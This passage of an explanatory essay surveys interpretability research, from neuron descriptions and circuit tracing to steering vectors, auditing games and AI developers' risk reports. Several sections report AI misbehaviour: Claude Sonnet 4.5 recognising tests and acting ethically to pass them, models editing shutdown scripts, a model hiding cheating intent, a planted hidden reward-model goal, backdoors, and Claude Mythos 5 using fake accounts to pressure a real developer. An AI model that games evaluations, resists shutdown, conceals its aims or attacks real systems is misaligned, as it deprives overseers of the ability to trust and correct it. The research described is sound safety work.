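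None of this shows that the neurons are hard to read, because a large model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each could still have a clear function. The study is an objection to treating sparsity as a sign that large models are simple, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90 percent. Even if every neuron is clear, reading the descriptions of those behind one token of the largest Gemma 3 model, at five seconds each, would take more than two weeks of continuous work.

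### Whether the descriptions hold for other text

A description can only be as good as the text it comes from. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what passages Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, used for its results. testingthewaters points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and that descriptions that hold for ordinary web pages would not be enough for that. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, the instructions that companies give their models, and prompts meant to get round safety training. An explanation should also let us predict more about what the model will do than we could guess from reading the prompt.

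The post offers no evidence that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such text. But Shone and Dunlap cite an older reason for concern, a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The experiment in which a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus partly addresses this concern, because those descriptions held beyond the text researchers had collected.

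Describing neurons from collected examples does not help with the cases that worry people most. Suppose a model contains a branch like the one in Hilton's example, which takes effect only in 2032. A neuron in that branch might be inactive on every passage in the corpus, so nobody would have a reason to describe it. Or it might respond to something ordinary the rest of the time, and its description would be accurate for billions of tokens but wrong once the branch took effect. The weights would still contain the connection, so a researcher would have a chance of finding it by tracing what could activate the neuron, but not by collecting examples alone.

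### From readable neurons to an explained network

Cammarata's essay drew very different reactions. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, one researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

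Cammarata conceded to the magazine that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The article appeared on 19 October, before the studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap. Potts's complaint about a hunch was fair then but is less so now, at least for the claim that most neurons have functions that can be described. *Media Monitor* gives no method for Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent, which is best read as a judgment of how much work remains.

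Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent could well both be about right. Cammarata is counting neurons that someone can describe. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which expects an explanation to let us deduce how well the network performs, and a list of descriptions doesn't do that. For instance, researchers could not deduce the accuracy of the 432-parameter *AlgZoo* network from the five neurons they could describe.

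A complete list of descriptions of a network's neurons can still fail to explain how the network works. In the three-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers, h₁ is active when *a* is larger than *b*, h₂ when *b* is positive and h₃ when *b* is negative. These descriptions predict perfectly when each neuron fires, but they do not explain why the output is the maximum. That also requires knowing how strongly the neurons fire and how the network combines them, in particular that h₂ − h₃ always equals *b*. In a large network, the descriptions may help to decide which combinations of neurons to try first, and this is probably their main value.

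Descriptions of neurons leave out the attention heads, and the connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons probably don't use superposition, partly because using it everywhere would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and all of them write to the same residual stream. The stream holds far fewer numbers for each token, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap. A later neuron that responds to "John" will therefore also pick up a little of many other things, and a researcher who wants to know why it fired has to work out which of them mattered.

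One could measure how far the descriptions fall short of an explanation by replacing every neuron in a model with guesses based on its description and checking how well the model still predicts text. The 73 percent that Tigges and colleagues report is for repairing the damage from one missing neuron while the rest of the model runs normally. If every neuron were replaced, each layer would receive the errors of all the layers before it.

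## Whether the parts add up to an account of behaviour

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network's parts work together, usually studying one behaviour at a time. They hope to combine what they learn about the parts into an explanation of each behaviour, and then combine those explanations into an understanding of the whole network.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time, by 3.56 points on average. They traced the circuit backwards from the output:

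1. Pair each sentence with a copy that has three unrelated names in it, so that no name repeats and nothing points to an answer.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace what one head contributes directly to the output with what it contributes on the copy. This is called path patching.
3. Measure how far the gap between the two names' scores falls. A large fall means that the head matters.
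4. Look at what the important heads attend to, guess what they do, and test the guess.
5. Repeat the procedure to find the earlier heads that influence the ones already found.

In the first round, Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. They named these name mover heads. They then found heads earlier in the network that steer the name movers away from "John", and heads earlier still that detect that "John" has appeared twice. The full circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

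When the researchers kept these heads and froze all the others at their average activations, the gap was still 87 percent of its normal size. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the neurons, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

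### When removing a part misleads

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The gap between the names fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their function. An experimenter who started by removing the name movers would have concluded that they hardly matter.

In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is removed. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the right name's score, and a later backup head adds nothing while the first is working but 2.8 points when it is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.2, so the ablation doesn't measure the 3 points that head contributes in the intact model. In GPT-2, some backup heads change what they do only after other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random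 parts of a network and so trains it to work without them, but they did not test the idea.

Two other heads in the circuit, called negative heads, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Removing them improves the model's performance on these sentences, so they look like faults. Wang and colleagues speculate that they stop the model from being too confident. The usual training loss is very high for confident mistakes. It is twice as high when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 percent as when it gives it 10 percent. If the speculation is right, negative heads help on sentences where the obvious name is wrong, and the test sentences included none of those. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar features in one of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that lowers the score of "Austin" just where "Austin"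 is the likely next word.

Because of self-repair, Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group, such as the name movers. But an automated search found combinations of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 points, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56. The circuit therefore describes fairly well how the intact model completes these sentences, but it predicts poorly what happens when several parts are removed together.

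Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits and found that, in two of them, removing 20 percent of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit matched the model.

### Training a network to have simple circuits

If ordinary networks are too tangled, researchers can train a less tangled one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections.

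They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic procedure deleted as many parts as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent on the right token. Deleting a part meant freezing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

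One of these circuits closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has only nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
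3. A positive value leads the model to output a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket detector's output over all the tokens so far. If the detector outputs 1 for each open bracket and 0 otherwise, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers predicted that the model would misjudge the nesting depth of very long lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. This prediction is more impressive than the one about Mary and John because the task itself gives little reason to expect the failure.

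Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and they consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers have had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

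A readable new model does not explain an existing one, either. The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers by different methods, and a sparse model might likewise work differently from the dense model that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each layer's activations into those of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The translated signals influence the dense model, but this does not show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

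*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models. The interpretable share of all parameters looks much larger because it includes the zeros, which need no explanation. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9 percent count as interpretable before any nonzero weight is explained, so the share among the nonzero weights is more informative.

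### Swapping what should not matter

A stricter way to test a circuit is causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a set of claims about which activations one could replace without changing the network's behaviour. For the circuit that closes quoted text, the test would go like this:

1. The explanation implies that only the type of the opening mark matters to the second neuron. Replace the neuron's value with the one it has in another passage that opens with the same type of mark.
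2. The explanation also implies that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant. Replace each outside activation with the value it has in some random passage.
3. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

A circuit can pass a test more easily if the parts outside it are frozen at their averages than if they are given real values from other inputs. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average is zero, so freezing it there removes its effect. Swapping in real values keeps the neuron as noisy as usual, and if the circuit is sensitive to that noise, the model's performance will suffer.

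Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The circuits for some tasks meet the first step's requirement, but many do not, and in early experiments the second step's requirement was much harder to meet than the test with averages. Gao's remark that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests refers to demands such as scrubbing a circuit, or replacing the model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, without making the model any worse. A score of zero means that nobody can yet substitute an explanation for the thing it explains. The explanations need not all be wrong, since small errors throughout a network may be enough to ruin its output. Gao's answer is to use weaker tests for now and make them stricter as methods improve.

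### Tracing one answer in Claude

Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some of this rigour to study large models that people already use. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) begin by training features to replace the model's neurons. Each feature is active on few tokens, and together the features learn to produce the same outputs as the layers of neurons they replace. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

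For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. The researchers prune the graph because the complete version can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, including features, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth.

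The replacement is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons at once in a smaller model with 18 layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error terms that correct whatever the replacement gets wrong, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but partly because of corrections that nobody can interpret.

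The method's best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps.

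This is strong evidence that the step through Texas is real. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The estimate is informal and may not hold for the prompts ordinary users write.

Some failures come from holding attention fixed. If the text is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Other failures come from the error terms. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error. This is worrying for safety, because people who try to misuse a model often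 write unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model predicts the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later, because its errors build up.

Other researchers have since extended the method and filled some of these gaps. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts joint replications by five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of why the model attends where it does. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through a model's own neurons, so they didn't need to train a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied tracing to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also takes images, but human experts still had to turn each graph into a circuit.

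### From one prompt to all prompts

The graph for Dallas explains one answer to one prompt. Ideally, researchers could read connections that hold for every prompt, as they would read a program. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate the strength of the direct connection between any two features without running the model, but many of the strongest connections make no sense.

They blame interference. In the earlier example of three features stored in a plane, storing feature 1 also affects the reading for feature 2, even if the two are unrelated. If they never occur together, this connection has no effect, but someone looking only at the weights would see a strong link. A large model has millions of features, so it has a great many such links.

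Giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together makes the picture clearer, but it hides cases where one feature prevents another from activating, because those two are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson went back to a one-layer model to study this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change is useful. Until then, nobody had identified particular interference weights in a trained language model and shown how they affected its performance.

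Features may also be too specific for an explanation of one prompt to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They work around this by grouping similar features by hand, but the right group can vary from prompt to prompt.

The researchers had their clearest success with the model's addition of two numbers below 100, where they could check all 10,000 sums. Most of the connections between features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds into features for sums that end in 5. But the researchers had mislabelled some features when they had seen them only on ordinary text. They had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9, for instance, represented the sum itself. Labels are probably even less accurate for features that represent vaguer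 concepts, such as the many involved in refusing a request.

### From one behaviour to all behaviours

The circuit that closes quoted text uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably matter for other things the model does. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt they could have traced that circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also chose examples that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

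Nobody could cover everything a large model does at that rate, so the search has to be automated. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for the groups of neurons behind many behaviours at once, and cites an earlier method that found thousands of circuits without being told which behaviours to look for. Such methods make it practical to find many circuits, but they don't necessarily make each circuit small. Gao and colleagues point out that circuits built from sparse autoencoder features can have thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections. Finding the smallest circuit is also intractable in the worst case.

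A complete catalogue of circuits would still not explain the whole model, because circuits interact. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt. In one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, some circuits pushed Claude to comply while others pushed it to refuse. Someone could understand both sets and still be unable to predict whether Claude would comply with a new prompt, since that depends on how strongly each set is active and on what else the model is doing.

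### From one answer to a long chain of reasoning

An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand one in an hour or two. At that rate, a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) of 10,000 tokens would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. That person would also have to connect the graphs, because each token becomes input for later ones and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

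One explanation can sometimes cover many tokens. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. Changing these features changed how the second line ended, and the planned rhyme also influenced the words leading up to it. However, the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they looked at.

Another way to save work is to trace only some of the tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. It selects tokens from the reasoning and builds a small graph for each sentence. This makes long texts manageable, but the check will miss anything important that happens at an unselected token.

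Agents' behaviour is even harder to explain because they act over many steps and respond to files, websites and other programs. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models into parts and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team changed direction partly because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Lindsey does not say that full decomposition is impossible. But after an incident, investigators mainly want to know what the model was responding to when it made a particular decision, and they may be able to learn this without explaining the thousands of tokens around it.

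## What functional and behavioural methods have achieved

Some researchers think that partial, higher-level understanding of an AI system, such as knowing what it was responding to, is enough for most practical purposes. They can point to cases in which methods that seek such understanding exposed a misleading safety test, explained alarming behaviour or uncovered a goal that other researchers had hidden. It is less clear whether these methods can show that a model is safe.

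### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The tests were measuring this ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, instead of alignment.

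Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded with a steering vector. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a very simple recipe:

1. Give the model a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and record its activations.
2. Do the same with a prompt along the lines of "you are talking to a real user".
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is roughly a direction for being in a test.
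4. Run the misalignment tests again, subtracting this direction from the activations while the model works.

When researchers subtracted the direction, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8 percent of the time. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test. Nanda says ambitious reverse engineering did not help here.

The vector may contain more than evaluation awareness, so the 8 percent does not measure how the model behaves with real users. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for whether the situation is a test and one for how formal it is. If the test prompt gives (4, 3) and the other prompt gives (1, 1), the vector is (3, 2). Subtracting it from an activation of (4, 2) during a test gives (1, 0). The first number now matches its value with a real user, but the second has fallen too. If the model is more careful in formal settings, the drop in formality could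 cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Experimenters can check for this by subtracting other vectors of the same length and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

The vector may also have removed too little, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls it only a partial fix. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 8 percent. But the auditors learned what they mainly needed to know, which was that they couldn't trust the 0 percent.

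### Directions for honesty and other traits

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is an example of representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend over studying circuits. Andy Zou and colleagues gave it that name in 2023. In its simplest form, researchers collect texts that differ in one trait, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, and compute

v = average activation on the honest texts − average activation on the dishonest texts

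They can then use *v* to read the trait or control it. To read it, they multiply a new activation *h* by *v*, entry by entry, and add up the products. The score is higher the more the activation resembles those for honest texts. To control the trait, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and a negative α should make the model less honest. "This direction tracks honesty" is a functional description, and its accuracy depends on the texts used to find *v*. If the honest texts were also shorter, *v* will partly track length.

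*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use a model's internals with further training and with prompting, which means telling the model in words what to do. Simple directions like *v* were among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, but prompting was the best way to steer the models. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both. Developers who can get the behaviour they want with a prompt therefore have little reason to use a steering vector. Evaluation awareness is an exception, because a model told that it is not being tested may still act as if it is.

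Nanda still finds autoencoders useful for generating hypotheses when researchers have no idea why a model is doing something, but not when they already have a concept in mind.

Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders all need examples or training. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do the same work without either. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

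A company with thousands of labelled examples of a kind of misuse should probably still train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when the misuse is new and no examples exist yet. They also have an advantage as steering vectors, because the model itself adds a neuron's output to the residual stream, whereas a trained vector may push the activations somewhere they never normally go.

### Why Gemini interfered with its own shutdown

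Some researchers study models without looking at their activations. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Palisade had told the models to allow the shutdown, but some edited the shutdown script so that they could carry on. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

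Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. They read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and found that it treated finishing the problems it had been given as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. This suggested that its instructions conflicted and it had resolved the conflict wrongly. If the model was instead trying to preserve itself, telling it clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems should make little difference. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda added this to the prompt, the resistance disappeared, both in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

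This is a good explanation of what happened in that experiment, and it needed only text. Tracing a circuit for editing shutdown scripts might have taken months and would not obviously have answered the question better. However, the result doesn't establish how models treat shutdown in general. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

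The method also depends on models writing down the reasoning that drives their actions, and training can undermine this. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

### Searching for a goal that someone has hidden

With Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, nobody knew the correct answer in advance. Researchers can create a known answer through an auditing game, in which they give a model a secret goal and ask other people to find it.

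Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents claiming that reward models have many odd biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models, along with a set of habits. It also learned not to reveal this.

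Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden goal. They were told nothing about the goal or how the model was trained. Three teams found the goal, using methods that included autoencoder features, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

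The auditing game is strong evidence that auditors can find a hidden goal without a full mechanistic explanation. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded because they looked inside the model, since the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The teams also knew there was a hidden goal to find. The game included only one model, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse a harmless one.

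Shone and Dunlap studied models with several kinds of behaviour planted by extra training, including backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They found the neurons behind the planted behaviour by comparing each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron before the extra training, and their auditing methods could find the behaviour from the weights. Such a comparison might expose a branch like the one in Hilton's example, which takes effect only in 2032, without anyone having to guess the trigger. But it requires an earlier version of the model without the branch, which does not exist if the branch arose during the original training.

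### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Two recent methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in words.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested one on a model that had learned to play a guessing game, in which it had to lead the user to the secret word "tree" without saying it. From the model's activations, the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles could often handle tasks unlike those they were trained on, and that they improved with more varied training data.

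It is hard to tell whether an oracle is describing the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from the text alone. If the text mentions leaves, bark and branches, the oracle could correctly answer "tree", but so could anyone who read the transcript. A fair test therefore needs questions that the text doesn't answer, or a comparison with a second model that sees only the text.

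A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check on how informative its descriptions are. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, researchers at Anthropic train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain.

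Anthropic has used the method on its own models. *Natural language autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. When another model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. In an automated version of the auditing game, AI agents using the method did better than agents without it, and could find what was wrong with a model even without its training data. This last result is encouraging because access to the training data had made the 2025 game easier.

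A description can contain a lot of information and still be false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the moon is made of cheese" whenever an activation represents a rabbit, and "fish can sing" whenever it represents a carrot. The reconstructor can learn which sentence goes with which activation and rebuild both activations perfectly.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to this. Training starts with Claude's written guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers replaced these with entirely implausible statements and trained an autoencoder for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. This autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible. The method was somewhat resistant to milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to Claude's guesses.

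A normal autoencoder's descriptions are plausible, but this may be partly because Claude's guesses were plausible, so they are best treated as leads. In the case of the unwanted languages, the lead pointed to training data that researchers could inspect. A description of a model as thinking about avoiding detection is harder to confirm, and relying on one without other evidence would be unwise. The autoencoder's developers corroborated their audit findings with independent methods.

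### Good scores that conceal a problem

Rebuilding accuracy is a proxy, which researchers measure because they can't directly measure what they care about. Pragmatic interpretability relies heavily on proxies to show whether a method works, and this has often been an improvement. For example, Google DeepMind's team learned more about autoencoders by trying them on practical tasks than by improving their rebuilding accuracy. But a proxy becomes misleading when training improves it without improving what it stands for.

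Shone and Dunlap found an example in unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Developers usually judge success by how badly the model then answers a set of questions, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested lower the score but appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seem to work much like a backdoor, with the dangerous topic as the trigger. Someone who found a way to disable the trigger might get the knowledge back. The behavioural description "the model can no longer answer these questions" was accurate on the test but misleading about the risk, and examining the neurons helped to show why.

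Tests of alignment have the same weakness. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game such tests. Developers could also undermine the Sonnet 4.5 method by training a model until its evaluation-awareness direction is no longer active. The model might stop recognising tests, or it might represent them in some other way that this direction doesn't capture.

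### When the systems outside the test are real

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

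Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models recognised the evaluation. Good behaviour can't settle this, because both explanations predict it. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help, though the result would again depend on what else the vector removes.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone, so its behaviour there doesn't reliably show what it would do if it knew the system was real.

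Anthropic's search for these cases shows how much purely behavioural methods can do. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed some transcripts from models with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. No current method could explain the mechanism behind even a small fraction of those transcripts. But the search could only find behaviour that had already happened and left a recognisable trace.

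### How much assurance this evidence gives

Companies now use evidence of this kind to argue that their models are safe enough to deploy. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations. The report gives four arguments for this claim, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the training that the current models received, and tests of those models. Anthropic says that each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

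Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one misaligned model in ten. If their failures are independent, together they will miss only one in 100. But if both fail exactly when a model recognises a test, they will miss the same models, so the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

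METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluations. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but it does little to rule out a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity for sabotage.

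The review of the August report is more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than public evidence suggested.

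Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They did not test the models, so the review is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about how the models would behave.

Partial understanding has therefore been enough to discover specific problems, and sometimes to fix them, but not to rule out problems that nobody has thought to look for. Full understanding might do that, but nobody can yet fully explain even the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*. For now, the argument that these models are safe depends heavily on what they can't do. The evidence for that is partly behavioural, so a model could distort it by deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. The argument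 will also weaken as models become more capable.

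## Whether an explanation held by a machine counts

A full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network's list of weights, so people may never be able to read it. AI systems could work through something that long. They already write descriptions of neurons, and a future system might find a complete explanation, check it and use it to answer people's questions.

If full understanding only requires a mechanistic explanation that leaves out nothing important, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine holds that explanation. But an explanation held by a machine necessarily fails the strictest standard that Gao's critic considered, which is that one person can answer any question about the network without handing the question to another system.

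### Three things to want from an explanation

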